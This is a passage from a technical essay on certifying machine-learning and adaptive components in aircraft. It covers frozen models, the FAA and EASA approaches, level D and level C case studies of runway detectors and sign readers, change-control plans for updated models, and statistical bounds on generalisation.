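| Requirements detailed enough to define all behaviour | Behaviour depends on what the controller has learned | Use the system's mathematical model as the software requirement |
| Traceability that exposes unintended functions | A trace may not cover everything the controller can learn to do | Prove that the code preserves the system's safety properties |
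| Tests with normal and abnormal inputs | There are too many learned states, and the right answer may be unknown | Use formal analysis to choose tests and predict results, with simulation |
| Structural coverage | It measures the code exercised, not the learned states | Use proof and static analysis, though these are inadequate for MC/DC |
| Limits on computing time and memory | The worst case may depend on what the controller has learned | Set limits and monitor them in flight |

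The second row conflicts with Jacklin's list, which does not count traceability among the harder items. Jacklin asked whether an applicant can produce the document, while Wilkinson and colleagues asked whether it would reveal unintended functionality. Theirs is the better test because the document is required in order to reveal unintended functionality.

The report's team believes its approach fits within existing regulations, but it left much undone. It ran out of resources before finishing the appendix, and some of the analysis tools the approach calls for did not exist. The team recommended trying the approach on a real controller, from requirements through flight test.

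### Whether aircraft need it

This effort is worthwhile only if adaptation offers something simpler methods cannot. Jacklin considers adaptive controllers "critically needed" to keep damaged aircraft flyable. Gain scheduling cannot do this, because nobody can work out gains in advance for every way an aircraft might break. Supporters of adaptive control often cite two crashes. In 1989, a DC-10 lost all its hydraulics, and the crew steered it with engine thrust alone before it crashed at Sioux City. In 1994, a Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh when its rudder swung hard over.

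Rushby answers that, in both cases, "a better airplane is the preferred solution". Backup hydraulics that a single failure cannot disable, or a rudder that cannot jam at full deflection, would remove the hazard and go through ordinary certification. For aircraft that end up in unusual attitudes, Rushby would leave the basic controls alone and add software programmed with recovery manoeuvres. Jacklin describes a similar existing system, a Garmin autopilot on Cirrus light aircraft with a button that levels the wings, even from 75 degrees of roll. The autopilot does not learn, and it was approved as a pilot's aid.

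Rushby also sees a problem in the certification argument. Any proof for a damaged aircraft must assume something about the damage, and a useful assumption is almost impossible to state. Part of a wing surface may be missing, or it may still be attached and flapping. One could keep a conventional controller for normal flight and switch to the adaptive one after damage, but Rushby thinks nobody could certify an automatic switch and no pilot would use a manual one.

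The supporters' best reply is that "a better airplane" usually means one redesigned after the accident. Engineers can remove the hazards they have thought of, and adaptation is meant for the rest. This is a fair argument that adaptation is needed, but it does not help show that adaptation is safe. Adaptation would be most valuable when the damage is unforeseen, but that is also when it is hardest to assure. There is then no accurate model of the aircraft for the stability proof, and testers do not know which cases to test.

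The case for adaptive control is easier to make for modest uses. Rushby finds it attractive to let an adaptive controller improve trim and reduce the number of gain sets while a simple certified controller can take over if needed, as in the Simplex architecture. This lowers cost and improves efficiency, and a failure to learn would not endanger the aircraft.

Military programmes have accepted adaptive control more readily. Wilkinson and colleagues mention its use in production versions of the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a guided bomb. In civil aviation, Nguyen reported in January 2018 that no adaptive flight control software had been certified for commercial airspace. Jacklin had written the same ten years earlier. It is less certain whether any authority has approved such software since.

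## Freezing the model and approving each update

Regulators currently avoid the problem of components that learn in flight by asking developers to finish training on the ground. Developers then fix the model's parameters and implement it as ordinary software. If they improve the model later, they need approval for the new version.

The FAA bases its policy on a distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency's first approvals will be for models that are not updated after deployment, starting with functions of low criticality. EASA will initially accept only models trained offline by supervised learning, and will not accept them in items at levels A or B. The draft industry standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, has similar limits, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*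 (2026) still lists the standard as under development.

### From the trained model to the aircraft

Freezing a model means choosing one point in its training. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes how Xwing, the autonomous-aircraft company where Durand and Dubois worked, trained a network to find runways in camera images. The team allowed up to 90,000 training steps but kept the version from around step 50,000, which had the lowest loss on images held back for comparison.

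People disagree about how much of this history the applicant must keep. Durand and colleagues argue that certification needs only the material to rebuild the chosen model (its architecture, settings and weights) and the data for its final tests. The same training data could produce many different models, so they want the evidence to concern the chosen one. They regard other training records as good practice. EASA expects the applicant to document the whole path from raw data to delivered model, so that engineers can find the cause of an anomaly, such as why the model missed a runway. The shorter list is enough to establish how well the model performs, but not to explain a failure of that kind.

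The chosen model has to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually has less memory than the training machine and must finish each calculation by a deadline. Engineers convert the model to fit these limits, and the conversion can change its output.

| What changes | What engineers do | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Store each weight in fewer bits, which engineers call quantisation | Weights round to the nearest available value |
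| Size | Remove weights that seem to contribute little, known as pruning | Small contributions disappear |
| Compiled program | Combine neighbouring layers to save time | Intermediate results round at different points |
| Processor | Run the calculation on another chip, perhaps in several threads | Additions may happen in a different order |

Suppose a unit has weights of 0.310, 0.200 and −0.508, and all three inputs equal 1. The sum is 0.002, so the unit is on. An 8-bit format might represent only multiples of 1/127. The weights then round to 39/127, 25/127 and −65/127, which add up to −1/127, so the unit switches off. This changes the unit's output by only 0.002, but a large network may contain thousands of such changes.

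Small differences matter most near a threshold. The Xwing detector discards any runway it detects with a confidence below 0.7. If conversion lowers a runway's confidence from 0.7004 to 0.6996, that runway disappears from the output.

Engineers can check the conversion by back-to-back testing, in which they run the trained and converted models on the same inputs and compare the outputs. They have to decide beforehand how much difference to accept. For a runway detector, they might require the two models to agree on whether a runway is present and to differ by no more than half a pixel on the position of each corner. If both machines use the same number format and order of operations, engineers can require the outputs to match bit for bit.

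Durand and colleagues take a more direct approach by measuring final performance on the converted model. They accept quantisation because the conversion is deterministic and the final tests include its effects. Comparing the trained and converted models is therefore less important for those tests, but it still matters for other evidence. For example, a mathematical proof about the trained network's weights does not automatically hold for the rounded ones.

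Agreement between the two models does not show that either is right. If the trained model contains the spike described earlier, a faithful conversion will preserve it, and back-to-back tests will pass at any reading.

The comparison also has to take place on something close to the final system. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that, under the draft standard, engineers must assess the match after integration and cannot verify it by examining individual software or hardware items.

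Most of the remaining work is conventional. A reviewer can check that the code performs the multiplications and additions in the model's description, and testers can measure speed, memory use and execution errors. Reviewers can also trace each weight in the code to a weight in the trained model, but they cannot trace that weight to a higher-level requirement.

### The Recommended Cruise Level function

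The clearest regulatory precedent is a small network from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot, who decides whether to use it. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Because the function only gives advice, it is at level D.

Collins and the FAA used an issue paper, which records how an applicant will handle a certification question that existing guidance does not settle. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, describe the white paper the company started with. It covered the network's design and intended use, including its operational design domain, and explained how Collins collected and prepared the data and trained the network, and with which tools and settings. It also presented test results for accuracy, reliability and the advisory function's other criteria.

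The FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations. The approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q, applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. Although the network was only one part of a larger software product, this did not reduce the rigour applied to it.

This approval covers the means of compliance, which a manufacturer must still use to obtain authorisation for a product. Bezzecchi and colleagues (September 2025) do not report that Collins had obtained authorisation or that the function was flying. Evans (2025), in *Certifying the Future*, recounts how Kyle Ford of Collins described the project to a conference panel that year. Ford said the company had worked with the FAA for over a year and aimed to test the certification path, since the function offered no new capability.

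The choice of function made the task easier because the older algorithm can supply a correct answer for almost any input the testers choose, so they do not have to rely on a fixed set of labelled examples. A network that reads camera images has no such reference. The published accounts also describe the kinds of evidence without giving the required accuracy or the number of tests, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the agreement was. The agreement does show that the FAA will consider a neural network under existing rules, at least when a wrong answer has minor consequences.

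### Why level D is within reach

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, make a more general claim. They argue that a learned system at level D can meet every applicable objective of the existing standards, with no new rules. They make four assumptions:

1. The analysis covers only the learned component. DO-178C applies unchanged to the operating system, drivers and other conventional software.
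2. The component does not learn in service.
3. A deep neural network is a fair representative of learned components.
4. Training is part of system engineering. The software team receives a finished model and writes code from it.

The argument depends mostly on the last assumption. DO-331, the DO-178C supplement on model-based development, already lets system engineers give programmers an executable model. The written requirements behind that model then count as high-level requirements, and the model itself counts as low-level requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues treat a trained network as such a model. Its arithmetic is simple enough for a programmer to implement directly, perhaps with an added description of the matrix operations.

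At level D, DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage, so the applicant does not have to trace the network's weights or show by inspection that the model is accurate. The applicant must still write sound high-level requirements, test the finished program against them with normal and abnormal inputs, and show that it works on the aircraft's computer, but none of these tasks requires knowing what any weight means.

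Dmitriev and colleagues found that guidance on graphics processors in aircraft covered only their use in cockpit displays. They see no additional objectives at level D and would treat such a processor like any other off-the-shelf chip, but they warn that processors with many cores pose a separate certification challenge.

This reading of the standard is persuasive, but the argument succeeds because level D leaves out the checks that a network would fail. Conventional level D programs skip the same checks, so the network is not treated more leniently. It is less clear whether the two are equally safe. A programmer who writes a level D program by hand usually understands it, even if no evaluator checks the details, while a developer who trains a network does not understand it in the same way.

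### The runway-sign study

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel test their argument on a network that reads runway and taxiway signs. They describe three uses for it. Reading signs aloud to a pilot would be level D. Warning the pilot about a "do not enter" sign, and braking if the pilot does not react, would be level C. Guiding an aircraft that taxis by itself would be level B or A.

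The researchers built the level D version. The network had to process an image in 100 milliseconds, recognise signs between 10 and 30 pixels high, and achieve an average precision above 95%, among other requirements. They chose the numbers in their system requirements arbitrarily, since no real aircraft was involved.

The researchers could find no public collection of airport-sign pictures, so they made one with a flight simulator. They selected 500 images from about 1,000 and used 55% for training, 15% for tuning and 30% for testing. They also labelled about 50 real images from cockpit videos on YouTube. The first networks did worse on the test images than on the tuning images. When the researchers examined the failures, they found that the data had too few examples of some conditions and that some sign positions were recorded incorrectly. They corrected the data and retrained until the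 network passed, with an average precision above 99% on the real and simulated test images combined.

Eleven development and verification objectives in DO-178C apply to this level D component. The researchers met some of them by testing and by having colleagues review the requirements and the training images. They judged that ordinary methods would meet others, including the objective that the program works on its target computer, but did not apply those methods. They ran all the tests on a desktop PC. The study makes a good case that the objectives can be met but does not provide a complete set of evidence.

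There were also few real images. A detector that was right exactly 95% of the time would have about an 8% chance of getting 50 independent images all right, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the detector meets the requirement.

### What stops the argument at level C

DO-178C requires low-level requirements and structural coverage at level C, but not at level D. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues dealt with this by adding a second network with a different design, which another person programmed in another language and trained on images from another simulator. A monitor compares the two networks' outputs and marks the result as invalid if they disagree on the type of sign or differ too much on its position. The paper argues that each network then needs only level D, while the whole system qualifies for level C.

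Of the 23 additional objectives, they met 14 directly. For four that call for testing the compiled program, they tested the trained model instead. They used the architecture to justify the other five, which include tracing the network to the high-level requirements and measuring how well the tests cover its code. The second network gives some protection against the first one's mistakes, but it does not make either network readable or show that either lacks unintended functionality.

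That protection depends on the networks making different mistakes. The researchers varied the design, the simulator, the programming language and the people. However, the data requirements for both networks specify the same three airports and signs 10 to 16 metres away, so both could fail on an unfamiliar kind of sign.

The monitor also has to be tolerant enough to keep the system useful. It compares the rectangles that the two networks draw around a sign by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. The researchers set the pass mark at 0.32 so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time. Two rectangles of equal size would pass even if one were shifted sideways by half its width, because they would score 0.33.

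Dmitriev and colleagues left the autonomous version for future work. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), an FAA-sponsored report involving GE Aerospace, attempts a level A case. It uses a different approach, Overarching Properties, which starts from a few general properties instead of a long list of objectives.

### What freezing changes

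A frozen model does not change in service, so tests of the approved version remain evidence about the version in flight. All aircraft of a type can carry the same parameters, and an investigator can rerun the exact model after an incident. Freezing also removes most run-time variation, as long as the program, processor and workload stay the same. Ford's summary to the panel was "Same input, same output every time".

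Freezing a model preserves the behaviour it learned from the data, including any faults particular to that model. Evaluators still cannot interpret the weights, and tests still provide little evidence about inputs that fall between the tested ones. Because a frozen model's behaviour is repeatable, a fault is easier to study once someone has found it.

Freezing the model also prevents the aircraft from adjusting to change. A frozen controller cannot learn to compensate for damage that its designers did not foresee, and a frozen vision system cannot adapt to an ageing camera. The vision system may become less accurate even though its parameters are unchanged, for example if airports replace their lights with a type that did not appear in the training images.

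Operators will therefore want new versions. Durand and colleagues trained their detector on runways at all 65 airports that Xwing's cargo airline served, so that in normal operation it would not be used on a runway absent from its training. An airline that followed this policy would have a reason to retrain each time it added a destination.

### Approving a retrained model

When developers modify approved software, they perform a change-impact analysis. They identify what changed, follow the trace links to everything that depends on it, and decide which reviews and tests to repeat. If a programmer changes how the spoiler program filters one sensor, the analysis might show that the code for a cockpit message is unaffected, so the old tests of that code remain valid.

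Updates are hard to approve because retraining can change every weight, and no trace links connect particular weights to particular behaviour. Even if developers retrain only the last layer, they know which weights changed but not which inputs the network will now treat differently, so the safe assumption is that any output may have changed.

An applicant can still keep some of the earlier evidence. For the runway-sign reader, the analysis might come out as follows.

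| Change | Evidence that may remain valid | Evidence to produce again |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the same network with more images | Review of the code; timing and memory tests | Review of the new data; all tests of the network's behaviour; comparison of trained and converted models |
| Move to another processor | Review of the data; tests of the trained model | Conversion checks; timing; tests on the new computer |
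| Install a different camera | Review of the code | Data from the new camera; tests of the network; probably retraining and everything that follows |
| Add snow to the operating conditions | Review of the code | Safety assessment; requirements; data; training; tests of the network |

Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that, under EASA's guidance, an earlier certification does not carry over automatically when the aircraft's computing platform or the development environment changes. The applicant must analyse any such change to determine which objectives to reassess.

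A better average score is not enough to justify an update, because the new version may fail on images the old one handled correctly. Suppose the old version fails on 100 of 10,000 test images and the new one on 80. If the two versions share only 30 of these failures, the update has fixed 70 failures and introduced 50. An evaluator would want to compare the versions image by image to see whether any of the 50 shows a "do not enter" sign.

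Test data also become less reliable as they are reused to check repeated updates. If an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the developers try 20 such models whose results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Durand and colleagues propose that a separate certification team keep the test images and tell developers only the general characteristics of any failures. This keeps the images useful for longer, but a product with frequent updates will also need new ones.

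### Agreeing on changes in advance

Medical device regulation has a procedure for this problem, which aviation lacks. The US Food and Drug Administration normally requires a manufacturer to make a new submission before a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission. The agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

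The first part of the plan describes the intended changes. For a program that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, the manufacturer might propose to retrain it on images from additional scanner models and to reduce false alarms. The agency expects a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the changes must keep the device within its intended use. Training the program to find broken ribs as well would need a new submission.

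The second part is the modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. It includes pass marks fixed in advance. In this example, the new version might have to find at least 95% of collapsed lungs in a fresh set of images and raise fewer false alarms than the old one. If it misses either mark, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan.

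In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. For instance, retraining on the new scanners might make the program worse on the old ones, so the manufacturer would explain how the protocol's tests would detect this.

The guidance allows plans for both automatic and manual updates, and the changes can differ from one site to another. In principle, each hospital's copy of a device could therefore adapt to local scanners while in service. However, the plan must still define the permitted changes and the tests. Automatic testing is also difficult to arrange, because a copy that retrains overnight must be tested on X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, which doctors may take days to supply.

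Aviation has no established equivalent for learned components. At the panel that Evans describes, Durand, by then at the aircraft maker Joby Aviation, said there could be "a sweet spot between static and self-learning systems", with periodic updates that avoid full recertification. Durand called safe updating the next big question and said regulators and industry still had to define the mechanism together.

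Aviation's closest precedent for updating a model without a new approval each time is its treatment of data. Airlines load new navigation databases every 28 days without getting the navigation software reapproved, because authorities accept the suppliers' process for preparing the data. DO-178C also has a category for data files that influence a program's behaviour without altering its code, and a network's weights look like such a file.

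Dmitriev and colleagues considered and rejected that category because the standard would require them to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which they think is impossible for a large network. A single weight has no reference to check it against, unlike a runway's position in a database, which someone can check against a survey.

An applicant could still propose a change plan through an issue paper. At level D the proposal would be fairly simple, because the protocol could repeat the tests that supported the first version and add an image-by-image comparison. At levels A and B, the FAA and EASA have not yet agreed on what evidence would justify the first version, so nobody knows which tests the protocol should contain.

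## Evidence about data, training and generalisation

An evaluator who cannot read a trained network can still examine the data and training that produced it. EASA bases its guidance on this approach, which it calls learning assurance. It consists of planned activities that give confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the data and training. Under the agency's full definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, the component must also meet its requirements at a specified level of performance and have "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". Generalisation is a model's ability to do well on inputs that were not in its training data.

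According to Aviation Today (2021), EASA proposed shifting the focus of assurance to the correctness, completeness and representativeness of the data, and to the learning and its verification. The agency thought the hardest part would be guaranteeing that a model performs adequately on data not used in training.

Learning assurance also changes what trace links connect. A reviewer of a runway detector might trace "find the runway in rain" to a requirement for rain images, and then to the images themselves, rather than to lines of code. Other links run from the delivered model back to the training run and the data. A reviewer can use these links to discover that the developers forgot to collect rain images, but not to find out which weights respond to rain or what else those weights do.

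### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left side goes down from the system requirements to the code, and the right side goes back up through tests of the code and then of the whole system. EASA adds another V to make a W. In the first V, developers train and test a model on their own computers, and in the second they turn it into aircraft software and test it again.

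The process applies to a machine learning constituent, which is one or more models and their data processing, treated as one unit for assurance. In a runway detector, the constituent would include the code that crops and scales the camera image, the network, and the code that discards weak detections.

| Step | What the applicant must show | Example for a runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The constituent's requirements are correct and complete, follow from the system's needs, and state the operational design domain (ODD) | Find the runway by day from 5 km away when visibility is at least 6 km |
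| Data management | The data are accurate, correctly labelled and suited to the domain, with separate sets for training, tuning and testing | Images of every runway type, season and daylight hour |
| Learning management | The developers had reasons for their choice of model, training method and performance measures | Position error measured at each corner of the runway |
| Training | Records link the model to a known data set and training run | Model 12 came from data set 7, with recorded settings |
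| Verification of the learning | The trained model meets its requirements on data held back from training, and tolerates disturbances | Tests with new images, including glare and blur |
| Implementation | Conversion to aircraft software preserves the model's behaviour | Back-to-back tests after rounding the weights |
| Verification of the aircraft version | The constituent still meets its requirements after integration | Accuracy and timing on the aircraft's processor |
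| Independent verification of data and learning | A separate check confirms that the data and the learning were sound | People who did not label the images recheck a sample |

The draft industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, takes a similar approach. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it leaves the system safety assessment largely unchanged and DO-178C completely unchanged, and adds a layer for machine learning between them.

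Much of the evidence in the table concerns how carefully the developers worked. Evidence of what the model does comes only from the verification steps, which mostly involve running it on a sample of inputs.

### Complete and representative data

EASA divides the process into numbered objectives. The data objectives are the most relevant to unintended behaviour, because training does little to control what a model does where it has no examples. Two of them, DM-07 and DM-08, require the applicant to define data quality requirements and then verify that the data meet them.

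A data set is complete if it includes every relevant condition in the ODD, and representative if those conditions appear in the proportions the aircraft will meet. The two aims can conflict. If one landing in 1,000 takes place in snow, a representative test set of 10,000 images contains about ten snow images. Even if the detector gets all ten right, its failure rate in snow could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Adding more snow images gives a more precise estimate of that rate, but the average score over all the images no longer estimates the error rate in service.

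Completeness also depends on how finely the applicant divides the domain. Suppose the ODD lists eight conditions, such as light, rain and distance, each with five categories. There are 390,625 combinations, so 10,000 images can cover at most 2.6% of them. If the applicant only has to include every pairing of two categories from different conditions, there are 700 pairings, and the same images could cover them all. Both counts leave out any condition that is missing from the list.

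In a two-year research project managed by EASA, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues looked for practical methods of meeting these objectives. The team, from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, published its report, *MLEAP*, in 2024. They identified more than 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness, reviewed over 80 publications and tools, and tried the most promising methods. No method isolated even a subset of the factors, and all the results needed expert interpretation. The experiments gave useful information about images and tables of numbers, but not about speech.

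The team recommends using the ODD to decide what data to collect, then using the trained model's mistakes to find what is missing. This helped in the runway-sign study described earlier, but the mistakes can reveal a neglected condition only if the test set includes some examples of it. Developers who forgot about snow when collecting the training images may well have forgotten it in the test images too.

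### Stability, robustness and explainability

EASA distinguishes stability from robustness, while other standards bodies tend to call both "robustness". According to Galibert and colleagues, EASA uses "stability" for ordinary inputs and "robustness" for adverse ones, such as unusual cases and inputs outside the expected range. For example, a stable runway detector gives nearly the same position if one pixel becomes slightly brighter, and a robust one still performs acceptably when the sun shines into the camera.

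Stability and robustness both bear on unintended behaviour. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 lists robustness and the absence of unintended behaviour together as a single challenge. Tests of stability and robustness are most useful when they go beyond the neighbourhood of a few known inputs. For example, the speed command of the component described earlier spikes for readings between 10 and 10.02. A tester who picks a reading at random has a 1 in 5,000 chance of hitting the spike, and also trying the values 0.01 above and below that reading raises the chance only to 1 in 2,500. However, Galibert and colleagues found that engineers can verify most stability and robustness properties only locally, meaning around particular inputs, except in some models with few inputs.

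The objectives also cover the training algorithm, which should not produce a very different model after a small change in the training data. Galibert and colleagues think statistical methods are suitable for checking this, but that the algorithm is probably still too large for formal proof. The seed experiments described earlier suggest that the result of the check depends on whether the applicant compares the models' average accuracy or their results on individual images.

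Explainability is the ability to give people understandable and relevant information about how an application produces its results. EASA expects one kind of explanation for engineers and investigators, and another for pilots and other users. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output. If full insight into the model is impossible, EASA expects additional safety measures.

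Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes a case that shows how explanations can help. A network for detecting aircraft mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. The explanation was that its training images included the Robinson R66, a helicopter whose rotor stands on a pylon shaped rather like a cone. With this explanation, the developers know what to fix, and could, for example, add pictures of cones labelled "not an aircraft". But they could look for the explanation only because someone had shown the network a cone. Reviewing the data might not have revealed the problem, since a correctly labelled picture of an R66 belongs in an aircraft detector's training set.

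### What a test set can prove

Objective LM-04 is to provide a numerical bound on generalisation. The simplest such bound comes from testing a finished model on data that was not used to develop it.

Suppose testers run a detector on *n* images and count the fraction it gets wrong. They want to know how far this measured error could be from the true error, which is the fraction it would get wrong over all the images it might meet. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, states that the chance of the two differing by more than *ε* is at most 2 exp(−2*nε*²). If the testers accept a chance *c* of being wrong, they can set this expression equal to *c* and solve for the gap:

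*ε* = √(ln(2/*c*) / (2*n*))

With 10,000 images and *c* = 0.05, the gap is √(3.69/20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the detector got 2% of the test images wrong, the testers can be 95% confident that its true error is between 0.6% and 3.4%.

The formula does not involve the number of weights or anything else about the inside of the model, so it holds for an opaque network as well as for readable code. Making the gap ten times smaller takes 100 times as many test images. Other formulas give tighter bounds when errors are rare. For example, by the 3/*p* rule described earlier, a detector that makes no errors on 10,000 images has an error rate below about 0.03%.

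The bound also depends on assumptions that are easy to break:

- **The model is fixed before the test.** If the developers try 20 models on the same 10,000 images and keep the best, the bound has to hold for all 20 at once. The 2 in the formula becomes 40, and the gap grows to 1.8 points.
- **The test cases are independent.** Suppose the 10,000 images are video frames from 100 landings, and the detector gets either every frame of a landing right or every frame wrong. The testers then really have 100 cases, and the gap is 13.6 points.
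- **The test images come from the same source as the images in service.** If 1% of the images in service show a condition missing from the test set, and the detector fails on all of them, those images alone add a full point to its error rate. Running more tests from the same source will not reveal this.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the result is an average. The spike affects only 0.02% of readings, far less than the 1.4-point gap, so a component could satisfy the bound and still have the spike.

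An error rate per image is also hard to relate to safety. A detector that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, and at an error rate of 1.4% it gets about 500 of them wrong. These errors may be harmless if they are scattered and the software averages over many frames, but disastrous if they all occur during one landing.

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) argues that a top-down safety assessment must influence the choice of performance measures. Galibert and colleagues found a large gap between the usual technical measures and what real applications need. One of their test cases was a program that transcribes air traffic control instructions, with a target of no more than 10% of words wrong. A ten-word instruction with one wrong word meets this target whether that word is a greeting or a direction such as "left".

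### Bounds that cover the training

Researchers have also tried to bound a model's true error from its error on the training data, which would save the applicant from relying on one test set. Hoeffding's formula does not apply directly, because the model was fitted to those examples. The bound has to hold for every model that training could have produced.

If there are *k* possible models, the 2 in the formula becomes 2*k*. That made little difference for 20 models, but a network with *W* weights, each stored in 8 bits, can take 256^*W* forms, because each weight has 256 possible values. The next table shows the resulting gap between training error and true error for a million training examples, again at 95% confidence.

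| Number of 8-bit weights | Largest gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 53 |
| 1,000,000 | 167 |

The last figure is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. A separate test set of a million images would give a gap of 0.14 percentage points for a network of any size.

Bounds of this kind are loose because they must hold even for the worst network in the family, including one that has memorised the training examples and learned nothing else, though training may rarely produce such a network. More refined bounds replace the number of possible networks with other measures of complexity, such as the size of the weights. However, Galibert and colleagues report that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network that scores better on them may generalise worse.

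The team tested several bounds on small examples and then on aviation tasks. For moderately sized networks, some methods gave precise bounds, which supports the expectation that performance on the test data will persist. For deep networks, the bounds were inconclusive. The team recommends supplementing them with statistical tests, simulations of different scenarios and analysis of the model's errors.

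Unlike a test-set bound, a useful complexity bound would cover every model the developers might train from the same family and data, so they could retrain with a different seed and keep the guarantee. At present this is realistic only for small networks. An applicant with a camera-based detector will usually need a deep network, and so has to rely on a test set and produce new evidence for each version. Both kinds of bound assume that the data resemble what the aircraft will encounter.

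### The European rules

EASA has published its guidance as a series of non-binding concept papers. The first, in December 2021, covered systems that assist people (Level 1). Issue 02, in March 2024, added systems that cooperate with people and can make automatic decisions under human oversight (Level 2). Until formal rules exist, EASA applies this guidance to individual projects through special conditions and certification review items, which serve much the same purpose as the FAA's issue papers.

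Proposed Issue 03 followed on 3 June 2026. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules or knowledge. It also covers advanced automation (Level 3), where the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August.

EASA began formal rulemaking on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal is limited to Levels 1 and 2 and to models that learn from data by supervised or unsupervised learning, according to the announcement reproduced in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Unsupervised learning uses training examples that come without right answers.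 EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

The rules are still some way off. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

### The delayed industry standard

ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to give applicants a method for machine learning that US and European authorities accept, as DO-178C does for ordinary software. SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. The draft they presented to the FAA in August 2025 covered only supervised learning in models that do not adapt in service, up to level C. It left out information security and human factors.

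The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from an SAE ballot and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but it missed that date. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A document of worked use cases and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require are due in June 2027.

EASA was already concerned that the standard might arrive too late to support its rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA will recognise the standard only if it continues to cover air traffic management as well as aircraft, keeps its full scope from data to implementation, and reflects practice across a wide range of companies.

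### Judging the process or the model

The FAA's more basic objection is that the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model they deploy. GE Research similarly concludes, in a report for the FAA, that traditional process-based certification is not sufficient for machine learning.

DO-178C also relies heavily on process, but evaluators can read the resulting code as well. With a neural network, only tests or mathematical analysis of the finished model can show that a well-documented process produced a bad result.

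In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements based on them and to show that the deployed system meets those requirements. The component with the spike illustrates what each characteristic might reveal. Suppose its developers collected correct outputs for every whole-number reading from 0 to 100.

| Characteristic | What it describes | Result for the component |
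|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the developers' data | Perfect, because none of the 101 readings falls inside the spike |
| Behaviour | The model's output inside and outside the ODD | Wrong between 10 and 10.02, but the collected data do not reveal it |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model is in use | 0.01 knots on average over the full range |
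| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | Probably lower if random tests hit the spike, but 10,000 tests have a 14% chance of missing it |
| Sensitivity | The change in output when the input changes slightly | Normal almost everywhere, but extreme inside the spike |
| Data completeness | How well the data cover the valid inputs | Complete at a spacing of 1, incomplete at a spacing of 0.01 |

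These are measurable properties of the model and its data, so they are better evidence than records of good practice. The results still depend on where the applicant measures them.

The committee replied to such concerns in its presentation to the FAA. Under the draft, applicants must still assess the hazards of each function, and they cannot use the standard for a function assessed above level C. The objectives become more demanding as the hazards become more serious. System-level requirements govern the model's performance as well as the data and the process, and the committee calls its approach performance-based. It also argues that a deployed model is simply software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. This point is less convincing, because a detector with a 2% error rate is "correct" only if someone has established that the aircraft can tolerate those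 errors.

Measurements of a model mean little without evidence about how it was developed. The Hoeffding bound, for instance, is valid only if the developers kept the test images out of training and did not reuse them to choose between models. Nobody can confirm this by examining the deployed network. EASA (2026) says more generally, in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it.

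The FAA is nevertheless right that a sound process does not show what the model does. The developers of the component with the spike could have labelled every reading correctly, kept their data sets separate and recorded every training run, and still have produced the spike. Evidence about the process and evidence about the model's behaviour address different doubts, and EASA's objectives already include tests of the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the authorities do not agree, applicants may have to certify twice, at a cost that could keep machine learning out of aircraft.

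## Searching for unintended behaviour and proving limits on it

Random testing needs about 15,000 readings to have a good chance of hitting the spike between 10 and 10.02. Engineers can do better by using the results of earlier tests to choose the next one, or by trying to prove that no input in a given set produces a bad output. If a search finds a fault, the developers can fix it, but finding none doesn't show that none exists. A proof shows that no input in the set violates the property someone wrote down, but it doesn't rule out other faults.

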